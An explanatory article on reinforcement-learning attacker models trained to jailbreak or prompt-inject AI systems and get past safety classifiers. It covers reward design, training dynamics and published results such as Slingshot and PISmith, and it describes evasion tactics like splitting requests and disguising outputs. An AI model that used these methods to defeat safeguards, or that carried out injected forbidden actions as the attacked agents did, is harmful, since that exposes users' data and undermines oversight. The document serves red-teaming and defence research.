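# Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning to get past AI safety classifiers

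## Safety classifiers, trained attackers and the reward between them

An attacker model is a language model that researchers train to write inputs that make another AI system fail. The system it attacks, called the target, is usually a chatbot or an agent that reads web pages and sends emails for a user. Safeguards are measures that companies add to these systems to stop harmful output or actions. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not and can block it.

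Attacker models can learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, gets a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The idea goes back at least to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one model to draw offensive replies out of another. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a trained attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses before it deploys a model widely. Developers want the attacks so that they can fix the weaknesses, but the training runs are also informative. Because the score goes up when the safeguard fails, a run is a fairly controlled test of what happens to the safeguard under direct attack.

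### Where a safeguard sits

Some safeguards depend on the target model itself. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests, so the same network writes both the answers and the refusals. A protective prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places around the user's text, and it also depends on the model to follow it. If an input gets the model to comply anyway, these safeguards provide no second check.

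A classifier can score each prompt before it reaches the target model. If it flags the prompt, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never receives the prompt. A classifier can also score the model's answer. Anthropic's output classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit, so a harmful answer may stop halfway through.

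These layers can differ a good deal in strength. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of Anthropic's system on a sample of prompts from a programme that paid people to attack it. The attack success rate, here the share of prompts that drew out a sufficiently detailed harmful answer, was about 16% for a model with no safety training. Refusal training lowered it to about 14%, stopping roughly one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% looks oddly low for an unprotected model. The paper says this is probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until the meaning changed.

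When one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer, an attacker can evade both by scattering a request across a longer, innocent-looking text and having the model answer in substitute terms that mean little without the question. To counter this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. Human attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older arrangement and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. That is about half the rate, though the ratio is uncertain because the newer arrangement had only two finds.

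### Two error rates and one threshold

A classifier typically produces a number, such as an estimated probability that a text is harmful, and its developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks the text. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts the system lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks.

No threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap. For example, a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask nearly the same question. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoners but also blocks more students, a tradeoff that Perez and colleagues noted for the classifier in their experiment. A better classifier can reduce the overlap, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger models and more training data both helped.

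Safety classifiers can refuse too many requests. The first classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested against human attackers held up well over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but they also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which is too much for a usable product. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Some of that improvement probably comes from the narrower rules, since the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% with the original rules. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

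Such small figures matter because harmless conversations far outnumber attacks. In a million exchanges, 0.38% is 3,800 interruptions and 0.05% is 500. Developers therefore tend to limit false alarms first, then detect as many attacks as they can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues, for example, capped false positives on collections of ordinary queries, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks under the cap. As a result, some harmful text will score just below the threshold, and an attacker who gets feedback can search for it.

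Users notice when a classifier flags harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed flagged conversations to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would do so, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, which also describes complaints from researchers within hours of the release. Such complaints lead developers to raise the threshold for flagging a conversation, which makes the classifier easier for attackers to get past.

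### The four-step loop

A small example shows how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a news site has two headlines for one story, and a program picks one for each visitor, at first with equal probability. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. After each click, the program slightly raises the probability of showing that headline again. If one headline draws more clicks, then after enough visitors the program will show it nearly always. The update uses only clicks, so nobody has to explain to the program what makes a good headline, and the headline's accuracy plays no part.

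An attacker model learns in the same way, except that its options are all the texts it could write. The model gives each text some probability, and this distribution over possible attacks is its policy. Training repeats four steps that move probability towards the texts that earn reward.

First, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting the target to explain how to launder money, and writes an input. The target then answers, or one of its safeguards refuses or blocks. Next, a judge scores the result. The judge may be a classifier, a language model answering a yes-or-no question, or a fixed rule, such as a check on whether a certain email was sent. Finally, the training algorithm changes the attacker's weights to make inputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the loop repeats. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*,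 Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) define the training objective as finding the attacker A that maximizes the average of R(M(A(g))) over goals g, where M is the target and R is the reward.

That expression can be computed from answers and scores alone, without access to the target's internals. An outsider with ordinary access to a chatbot can often get or approximate both.

The judge and the safeguard are easy to confuse, since both may be safety classifiers. The safeguard is meant to keep the attacker from getting harmful output, while the judge only decides whether an attempt counts as a success. A judge that makes errors will reward some attacks that the safeguard stopped, and these are false wins. The two roles nearly merge in *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains a small network to alter existing prompts and, to save money, leaves the target language model out of training. The reward rises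 as Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, becomes less confident in the correct label. *RL-ATTACK* tries the altered prompts on real targets only after training, on the hypothesis that prompts that fool the classifier will also work there.

### Which attacks, and against which safeguards

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows it while working for the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks are usually used to produce publicly harmful content, whereas injections are used to harm specific people by leaking their data or deleting their files.

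A filter against jailbreaks looks for harmful subject matter, while a filter against injections has to spot instructions in a place that should hold only data. Those instructions may look ordinary, such as "send this email" or "delete that file". As Beutel and colleagues point out, an injection can aim at anything the user did not ask for, even a reply in another language, so no single classifier of unsafe text can serve as the judge for all injections.

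Attacks can also be static, taken from a fixed list written without regard to the safeguard under test, or adaptive, changing according to how the safeguard behaves. An attacker model is adaptive when it is trained against the defended system itself, which is how *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term. Static tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and protected by a classifier named PIGuard. A standard fixed injection never succeeded, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

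That 71%, however, came from a search procedure, in which a language model with fixed weights keeps rewriting its best attempts so far, and not from reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against four of the twelve defences in the study: one protective prompt, two methods that retrain the target, and one detector that relies on a hidden key. They used search and human competitors against the four stand-alone classifiers.

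Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, or refusal training and related methods, and less of it tests classifiers alone. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find prompt injections against its browser agent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) also gives prompt injection as the purpose of the newer system, GPT-Red.

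There is some direct but limited evidence about classifiers. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work lacked a principled test against safeguard models, and they supply one. They used Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma to screen the inputs and outputs of small open-weight models, and report that their attacker got past all of them, though ShieldGemma seemed to block more. But the attacker learns only which of a few kinds of rewriting to use, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate model does the rewriting. An attack counts as successful if the answer resembles a reference answer closely enough and contains no refusal words, which doesn't show that the answer would help anyone do harm. Anthropic's classifiers, which are probably the strongest with published tests, were tested mainly against people.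 Claims about safeguards in general are therefore better supported than claims about the best classifiers.

### Three kinds of pressure

A trained attacker's reward rises when a safeguard fails, so the attacker is directly rewarded for circumvention. Ordinary training seldom rewards circumvention directly, and two other cases should be distinguished from this one.

A model can learn to get past a safeguard even when it is rewarded for something else, if getting past the safeguard helps it earn that reward. For example, a coding agent might be rewarded for finishing tasks in a system where a filter blocks certain commands. If the attempts that get past the filter finish more tasks, training will reinforce getting past it, although the designers never asked for that. The strength of this effect depends on how often the filter gets in the way and whether a legitimate route yields as much reward.

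In other cases the reward does not depend on the safeguard. A model trained to translate, for example, gets the same score whether or not its outputs would pass a filter for weapons instructions. Its refusals might still weaken as the weights change, but the reward does not favor weaker refusals.

Safeguards plausibly fail fastest when a model is rewarded directly for getting past them, more slowly when getting past them only helps it earn some other reward, and more slowly still, if at all, when doing so earns nothing. This ordering has not been established, because the attacker experiments use only direct reward. They can show how quickly and completely a safeguard fails in that case.

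Speed is easier to measure than completeness. It is the number of training steps, or queries to the target, before attacks begin to succeed. For completeness, an attack success rate may be the share of single attempts that work or the share of goals that the attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts, and these can differ widely. If a safeguard lets through 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It also matters whether the attacker has one method that works on nearly every question in a domain, which Sharma and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, or needs a different method for each question.

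An answer that gets past a classifier may be less useful than the model's normal work. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% without the attacks to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other.

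## What the attacker is rewarded for

An attacker model learns to do whatever raises its reward, so a training run tests a safeguard only if the reward goes up when that safeguard fails. This is hard to arrange, partly because experiments often use safety classifiers both as the safeguard under attack and to score the attacks.

### One classifier, two jobs

The attacker is rewarded for answers labelled harmful when a classifier is the judge, but it needs a harmless label when a classifier is the safeguard.

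Papers often blur the jobs of judge and safeguard, since many of the models that researchers use as judges were built as safeguards. Beutel and colleagues name Llama Guard as a possible judge, and in their jailbreak experiment they used OpenAI's own moderation classifier. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) compares several guardrail models (another name for safety classifiers) and picks one, HarmAug-Guard, to set the reward. Results from such a setup are easy to misread. The simplest attacker that Beutel and colleagues trained had a 96% success rate at setting off the moderation classifier, not at getting past it. The safeguard it overcame was the target's own safety training.

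A single classifier cannot serve as both the safeguard and the judge of harm on the same text. Let C be 1 if the classifier labels an answer harmful and 0 if it labels it harmless. An attack succeeds only if the judge gives C = 1 and the safeguard gives C = 0, so with one classifier in both roles the reward is C × (1 − C), which is zero for every answer. Using a graded score instead of a label doesn't help much. If the classifier gives a number s between 0 and 1, then s × (1 − s) is highest at s = 0.5, and the attacker learns to produce answers that score near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Some of those answers may be harmful, but the score doesn't show which. Training therefore requires an independent judge that can recognise harm the safeguard missed.

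The same classifier can both judge harm and serve as the filter the attacker must evade, if it reads a different text for each. In *There are Levels to It* (2025), the attacker's reward rises with a guard model's harm score for the target's reply and falls with the same model's score for the attack. The attacker can do well on both because an innocent-looking prompt sometimes draws a harmful reply. Without the penalty for the attack's score, the attacks did not become harder to detect. But this reward only tests the guard model as an input filter. A developer who also ran it on the replies would catch the ones that earned the most reward.

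### Harm, passage and goal

A general form of the reward is

R = H × P × G

where H is the harm in the answer according to an independent judge, P is 1 if the exchange got past the safeguard and 0 if it didn't, and G is how well the answer serves the attacker's assigned goal. H and G run from 0 to 1. Published rewards often leave out one of these terms or merge two of them, and it is worth checking which.

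Suppose again that the goal is to get the target to explain how to launder money, and that a classifier screens the target's answers.

| What happens | H | P | G | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives instructions, but the classifier blocks them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The target refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives a harmless history of money-laundering law | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The target gives instructions and the classifier lets them through | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

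If the safeguard under test is refusal training, a refusal sets P to 0 as well, and the reward is still zero.

Multiplying the three terms matters because averaging them would give the history lesson a score of 0.5, which an attacker could get on every attempt without causing any harm. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn that adding the terms encourages this kind of drift, in which the attacker removes the harm from a request to avoid a refusal. They multiply two scores instead. One is zero for a refusal and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the reply is. The other comes from an independent judge model that compares the reply with the original request. The judge's scores correlated well with human ratings (0.84), though the sample was small, at 100 examples.

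*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a similar rule. A language model gives each reply three scores out of ten, for harm, detail and relevance to the goal. The reward is the relevance score multiplied by the sum of the other two, so a reply that scores ten for both harm and detail but one for relevance earns a tenth of the maximum.

Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiments give some evidence of what happens without multiplication. They averaged the moderation classifier's score with the answer to a yes-no question about the specific goal. An attacker could therefore earn half the reward by satisfying only the classifier, and their attackers learned to do roughly that. One version succeeded in 89% of attempts when judged by the classifier and 15% when judged by the question about the goal. Two versions that were also rewarded for variety reached 79% and 86% when judged by the classifier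 and 3% when judged by the question. Beutel and colleagues note that multiplying the two scores would change what the attacker learns. They did multiply when combining success with their other aims, because this makes an attacker less likely to give up on one of them.

Checking an attack against its goal before querying the target can also save money. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) compares what the attacker writes with its goal and gives no reward if the two are too far apart. Earlier methods compared the goal with the target's answer, so they had to query the target even for attacks that no longer matched the goal. The paper offers a theoretical argument that the early check is a sound substitute. The check might still discard a well-disguised attack, since a disguise is meant to look unlike the goal.

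Getting past a safeguard also counts for little if there was nothing for it to catch. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that tries to hide personal data from a detector. The attacker is given a value, such as a phone number, and has to include it in a text. Its reward depends on how confidently the detector misses the value. The attacker could make the detector find nothing by leaving the value out, but then the detector would be right. The attacker therefore gets no reward unless a second check finds the exact value in the text.

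### What partial credit teaches

Under the product formula, three of the four outcomes in the table earn zero, so the attacker gets no more reward for a near miss than for a hopeless attempt.

The simplest reward is binary. In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which attacks models that read both images and text, an independent safety model gives 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for anything else. This reward is easy to interpret because its average is the attack success rate, as measured by that safety model. But many training methods work by comparing several attempts at one goal, so they provide no learning signal when every attempt scores zero. *Learning to Inject* (2026) calls this the central obstacle to using reinforcement learning for prompt injection.

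Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 20 gets past an input filter, and one in 20 of those draws a harmful answer, so one attempt in 400 succeeds. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts at each goal, about 97.5% of these groups contain no success, and the attacker learns nothing from them if its reward is binary. But about 40% of the groups contain at least one attempt that got past the filter.

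A staged reward gives the attacker some credit for each barrier it passes. Liu and colleagues describe one for systems with an input filter. A blocked request earns nothing, while one that gets through and draws a reply can earn an intermediate amount even if the reply is harmless. The attacker can then learn to pass the filter before it learns how to get harmful answers. They left this term out of the runs they report because those targets filter only outputs, so their results don't show how much it helps. The easiest way to pass a filter is to ask for something harmless, so the credit for passing probably has to be small or depend on keeping to the goal.

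Stages can also be turns in a conversation. *TROJail* (2025) gives an intermediate message no reward if the target refuses it, and otherwise a reward equal to the harm score of the target's reply. It also rewards replies that stay relevant to the original harmful request, with more weight on later turns. This lets the attacker learn which opening messages tend to lead to harmful replies, instead of learning only from how the conversation ended.

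Within a single stage, a graded reward scores some failed attacks higher than others. The judge that Liu and colleagues use scores how well the target complied with its policy, and the attacker's reward rises as that score falls. An attack that gets the target to engage with part of a request therefore receives more reward than one the target flatly refuses. The threshold for counting an attack as a success does not change, which seems wise because otherwise partial engagement would inflate the reported success rate.

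If the reward gives partial credit, training may favour an attacker that never gets an unsafe answer. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, the judge gives 0 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one. An attacker that gets a controversial answer every time averages 0.5. One that gets an unsafe answer in 40% of attempts and a refusal in the rest averages 0.4, so training would favour the first attacker.

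*David vs. Goliath* (2026), in which one agent tries to talk another into breaking its rules, gives a rough idea of how much partial credit helps. Software checks the state of the environment to see whether the attack worked, so success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A language model separately awards up to one extra point for a coherent strategy, whatever the outcome. When the researchers removed that extra credit, success on the hardest unseen goals fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. The attacker evidently still learned most of what it needed, but the loss would presumably be larger in a setting where early successes were rarer.

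In *Learning to Inject*, a feedback model compares each new attack with the best one so far, and the probability it assigns to the new one being better becomes part of the reward. This gives the attacker partial credit even when both attacks fail. However, the attacks the feedback model rates highly might not be the ones that work on the target. The reward also includes actual success, which should eventually correct the attacker.

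Nasr and colleagues had the same difficulty with their search attacks. They observe that a binary score makes the procedure little more than random search, so they also gave the search the target's responses and a critic model's scores from one to ten. For their reinforcement-learning attackers, they mostly used a finer measure, the probability that the target assigned to the specific text the attacker wanted it to write. For the protective prompt and one of the retrained targets, they combined this probability with a harm classifier's score.

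### Atoxia and GenBreak

*Atoxia* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes the whole reward from the target's probabilities. The attacker reads an existing harmful answer and writes a question that might lead to it, along with an opening for the reply. The reward is log π(y\*|x), where π(y\*|x) is the probability that the target would continue the attacker's text x with exactly the given answer y\*.

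The logarithm is useful because any particular long answer is extremely improbable. If a change in the question raises the probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the target will still practically never write that answer, but the reward goes up by about 6.9. So the attacker learns from attempts that a binary judge would score as identical failures. Training also doesn't need a judge.

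This convenient reward has drawbacks. Computing it requires the target's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, so Du and colleagues trained against open models and then tried the attacks on closed ones. The reward also favours one wording, and an equally harmful answer in different words may earn little. In the general formula, the given answer supplies both the harm and the goal, but P is missing, so an attacker could earn full reward in training by drawing out answers that any competent output filter would block. Du and colleagues suggest that their fluent prompts would get past filters that look for gibberish, which is plausible, but the reward doesn't measure this.

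*GenBreak*, a 2026 conference paper on image generators, includes the missing term. According to the paper, some earlier attacks produced highly toxic images with prompts that filters easily caught, while others got past the filters but produced nothing very harmful. GenBreak's attacker is a language model that writes prompts for a stand-in image generator. Its reward combines several signals to improve both image toxicity, which corresponds to H, and evasion, which corresponds to P. The training also aims to keep the prompts coherent and varied. This makes GenBreak a more direct test of a filtered system than Atoxia, but a combined score can still hide a weak result on one signal, so toxicity and evasion are best reported separately as well as together.

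### Why not deploy the judge?

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) raised an objection to much of this work. Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, often begins with a classifier that can recognise the harmful output. Developers who have such a classifier could use it to filter the model's outputs or its training data, which would limit the value of the attacks. In the formula, if the defender uses the judge as the safeguard, P becomes 1 − H and all the attacker's wins from training disappear.

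In Atoxia, for example, Du and colleagues tested their attacks on GPT-4o, a chatbot model from OpenAI, and also used GPT-4o to judge which answers were toxic. It labelled 25% of its own answers to single attempts by one of the attackers as toxic. A developer willing to pay for a second query could therefore have caught those answers before any user saw them.

Casper and colleagues started without a classifier. They sampled what the target says in normal use, had people label the samples, trained a classifier on the labels and then trained an attacker. To find false statements by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, they collected labels for 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false or neither. Their classifier labeled about 30% of the original statements false, compared with 74% of those the trained attacker drew out. They also trained an attacker using a classifier built from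 an existing collection of true and false claims. This attacker raised the share of text labeled false from 61% to 95%, but the text was mostly toxic or violent and contained no claims that could be true or false.

The second result weakens the objection, since a classifier that is easy to fool as a judge would also make a poor filter. The first result is less conclusive than it looks, because the 74% comes from the same classifiers that set the reward, and the evidence that the statements were false comes mainly from reading examples. Besides, a developer can deploy the new classifier too, and Casper and colleagues list output filtering among its uses.

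One reason not to deploy a judge is that it may be too slow or need too much computation. A judge runs only during training and testing, while a filter runs on every message and users have to wait for it. Liu and colleagues point out that using a large language model as the judge requires a network call for each attack. But this is probably the weakest reason not to deploy one, because developers can train small models to imitate large ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 421-million-parameter model on a larger judge's labels, and its agreement with that judge improved markedly. HarmAug-Guard is also a small model trained to imitate a larger guard model.

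False alarms are a better reason. On JailbreakBench, a standard test set, HarmAug-Guard caught 98% of the harmful requests but also flagged 27% of the safe ones. On ToxicChat, another test set, it flagged 7.2% of safe inputs. Even the lower rate is more than a hundred times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest system flags. False alarms matter much less for a judge, because nearly every exchange it sees in training is an attempted attack. A judge can also miss a great deal and still be useful. The classifier that Casper and colleagues trained recognised only 44% of false statements in a validation set, and they argue that its accuracy matters less than whether it gives a suitable reward. That is true up to a point, but a judge's mistakes can also produce false wins.

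The most convincing reply is that a judge may have information that no deployed filter could have. No single classifier can judge prompt injections, so Beutel and colleagues used a separate question for each goal, which gives their judge information about what the attacker planted. The check for a hidden phone number works because the researchers chose the number, and the environment check in *David vs. Goliath* depends on knowing which outcome would be a violation. None of these could be installed as a general safeguard, so the objection is weak against them.

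The argument holds up better for jailbreaks, where the harm is usually visible in the answer and a filter that reads the whole exchange has nearly the same information as the judge. If an attacker beats a refusal-trained model, and its reward came from an affordable classifier with few false alarms, the obvious next step is to put that classifier on the model's outputs and train the attacker again. The new run would need a different judge that can recognise harm the first classifier misses.

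## How the attacker learns and how quickly it succeeds

Each finished attack receives a single number as its reward. The number doesn't show which words helped or what the attacker should have written instead, so the training algorithm has to infer that by comparing many attacks. How well this works depends largely on how often the attacker succeeds before training begins.

### The policy-gradient step

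Let π(a) be the probability that the policy writes attack a, and R(a) the reward that a earns. The attacker's average reward is J = Σ π(a) R(a), summed over every text it could write. Training needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Because the gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of ln π(a), this can be written as

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ln π(a)

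The right-hand side is an average over attacks drawn from the policy, so the algorithm can estimate it from a sample. In each policy-gradient step, the algorithm generates some attacks and collects their rewards. For each attack, it then shifts the weights in the direction that makes that attack more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. The formula doesn't contain the gradient of R, so training doesn't require access to the target's internals.

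In practice the algorithm first subtracts a typical reward from each R(a), and the difference is called the attack's advantage. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The subtraction makes the estimate of the update less noisy. It doesn't change the update's average direction, because the probabilities always sum to one.

A language model writes an attack one token at a time, so ln π(a) is a sum over tokens. Every token in an attack usually gets the same advantage, so if a successful attack contains a useless phrase, training reinforces that phrase along with the part that worked. Training can separate the two only by comparing many attacks.

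### Twelve attacks on one goal

Older methods train a second network to estimate the typical reward, which takes a lot of memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and the group's own average serves as the typical reward. Both *Learning to Inject* and Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, start from this group-relative update. The advantage of attack i is

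A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the attacker writes 12 attacks on one goal, and one succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.276. The successful attack gets an advantage of (1 − 0.083) / 0.276 = 3.32, and each failure gets (0 − 0.083) / 0.276 = −0.30. The update pushes the attacker strongly towards the attack that worked and weakly away from each of the other 11. If six had succeeded, the advantages would be +1 and −1. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so if 11 had succeeded, the one failure would get −3.32.

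Most versions also clip the update, so that training stops changing an attack's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction. This limits how much one lucky success can change the policy in a single step.

If all 12 attacks fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^12, where p is the probability that a single attack succeeds. This chance is 18.6% when p is 1.7%, but falls to 1.2%, or about one group in 84, when p is 0.1%.

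This is why progress can stall and then jump. Suppose that each group containing a success doubles the attacker's success rate. Starting from 0.1%, the attacker needs about 158 groups on average to reach 1.6%, and only about 14 more to reach nearly 100%. The doubling is an arbitrary assumption, and real runs won't be so regular. But each success makes the next one easier to find, so a plot of the success rate would look flat for most of the run and then rise sharply.

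If someone stopped the run during the flat part of the training curve, the safeguard would appear to hold. Without more information, they couldn't tell whether it was holding or the attacker hadn't yet found a successful attack by chance.

### How far the policy has to move

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the attacks a that the trained policy writes, where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities of a under the trained and starting policies. It is measured in nats and is 0 if the policy has not changed.

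There is a simple answer to how far a policy must move before every attack succeeds. Let S be the set of inputs that beat the safeguard, and let p be the probability that the starting policy writes one of them. A policy that always succeeds must put all its probability on S. For any attack in S, π₀(a) equals p times π₀(a|S), where π₀(a|S) is the starting policy restricted to successful attacks. Substituting this into the definition gives

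KL(π, π₀) = ln(1/p) + KL(π, π₀(·|S))

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero when π equals π₀(·|S). The minimum divergence is therefore ln(1/p), which is 4.1 nats if p is 1.7% and 13.8 nats if p is one in a million.

The policy that achieves this minimum is the starting policy with its failures removed. An attacker could get the same attacks without training by sampling from the original model and discarding the failures, which takes 1/p attempts per success on average. With training, the attacker makes most of those attempts in advance.

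These distances are small. Over a 70-token attack, 13.8 nats is about 0.2 nats per token, so the trained policy makes each token it chooses about 1.2 times as probable, on average, as the starting model did. A safeguard that lowers the success rate from 1.7% to one in a million makes success 17,000 times rarer but only slightly more than triples the distance the policy has to move.

The number of attempts before the first success, however, rises 17,000-fold, from about 59 to a million. Safeguards that make success rare but not impossible therefore protect mainly by making it hard to find. This can help a great deal if the developer limits how often anyone can try, but much less if the attacker can learn from near misses or practise on a similar model they run themselves. p is zero and the distance infinite only if no input works at all.

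The derivation makes three simplifications. First, it considers one goal, whereas a real attacker must pursue many goals with one set of weights. Second, it assumes that the input alone determines whether an attack succeeds. A real target's output is partly random, so the same attack may work once and fail the next time. ln(1/p) is then still a lower bound, but there may be no policy that always succeeds. Third, it puts no limit on what the policy can represent. A real network can't adjust the probability of each text separately, so it will probably have to move further than the minimum. Many training methods also penalize moving far, which affects how varied the attacks stay.

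### Slingshot

Slingshot, the attacker in *David vs. Goliath*, is an example of an attacker that succeeds only rarely at first. Its target is a model that controls simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Slingshot has no tools and can only talk to the target. It wins if the target carries out a forbidden action, such as sending someone's personal data. The target's defenses are its refusal training, a prompt that tells it to be vigilant, and the option of ending the conversation. It has no separate safety classifier, so the results don't show how well one would stop Slingshot.

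The researchers chose the tasks by running an untrained attacker 100 times on each candidate. They trained Slingshot on 70 tasks where the untrained attacker had succeeded between 6% and 20% of the time. They tested it on 41 other tasks where the untrained attacker had succeeded at least once but no more than 6% of the time. In both sets, most of the failures had to involve an explicit refusal, so that training would teach the attacker to overcome refusals and not just to give clearer instructions.

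This choice affects speed because a group of 12 attacks has a 52% chance of containing a success when the success rate is 6%, and a 93% chance when it is 20%. Slingshot therefore avoided most of the period in which the success rate stays flat. Half of its training conversations were also against a version of the target without the extra security warnings. According to the paper, an attacker makes too little progress when trained only against a hard target, while attacks learned only on an easy target may not work on a harder one.

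On the 41 held-out tasks, the success rate per attempt rose from 1.7% before training to 67.0% after it (95% confidence interval roughly 55% to 77%). The share of attempts that the target refused fell from 66.8% to 10.0%. The average chance of at least one success in ten attempts rose from 15.0% to 80.4%. On the tasks that each version of the attacker solved at least once, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

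The last figure slightly overstates Slingshot's performance because it leaves out the tasks Slingshot never solved. The numbers are consistent with Slingshot solving about 33 of the 41 tasks, mostly on the first or second attempt, and failing all 100 attempts on each of the other eight. The untrained attacker had solved each of those tasks at least once in the selection runs, so training apparently made the attacker worse on about a fifth of the tasks and very reliable on the rest.

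The policy needs to move less to raise its success rate from 1.7% to 67.0% than to reach 100%. If p is the old rate and q the new one, the minimum KL divergence from the old policy is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), or about 2.1 nats. The paper doesn't report how far the policy actually moved.

Slingshot learned to write short, commanding attacks of around 70 tokens, although the researchers had expected it to develop elaborate persuasion over several messages. A version trained to send only one message peaked at a 73.1% success rate, against 77.4% for a version that could send three.

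The researchers trained Slingshot against a single model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, then tried it on other models without further training. They compared it with the untrained attacker under two sets of instructions, one that only stated the goal and one that told it to use strategy and stealth.

| Target | Untrained, goal only | Untrained, told to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
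| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56.0% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had picked tasks that were hard against Qwen, and many of them were not hard against Gemini. Simply stating the goal worked 40.7% of the time against Gemini, and the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap.

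Slingshot had a 39.2% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers retrained to ignore instructions hidden in outside data. The model is designed to receive such data in a separate slot. Slingshot sends its attacks as user messages, and the test didn't use the slot, so the result isn't evidence against the defence in its intended role. It is still odd that the attack succeeded far more often against the retrained model than against the original, where the rate was 11.5%. The paper suggests that training against one kind of attack may weaken a model against others, which is plausible, but the evidence is one pair of models.

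Training didn't help against the last three models in the table. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts, compared with 62% of attempts by the same attacker model without training. Training had apparently produced a style of attack that worked against Qwen but that these models easily detected.

### When success is rare

Slingshot's designers avoided the worst of the problem by choosing their training tasks. An attacker facing a strong defence may not have that choice.

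Yin and colleagues trained an attacker to write prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model designed to resist them. They trained it on only 100 examples from one set of questions and tested it on 13 benchmarks covering question answering, summaries and long documents. With the ordinary group-relative update, the attacker's average reward hardly rose during training, and single attempts succeeded 5% of the time on average. With their modified method, PISmith, single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average.

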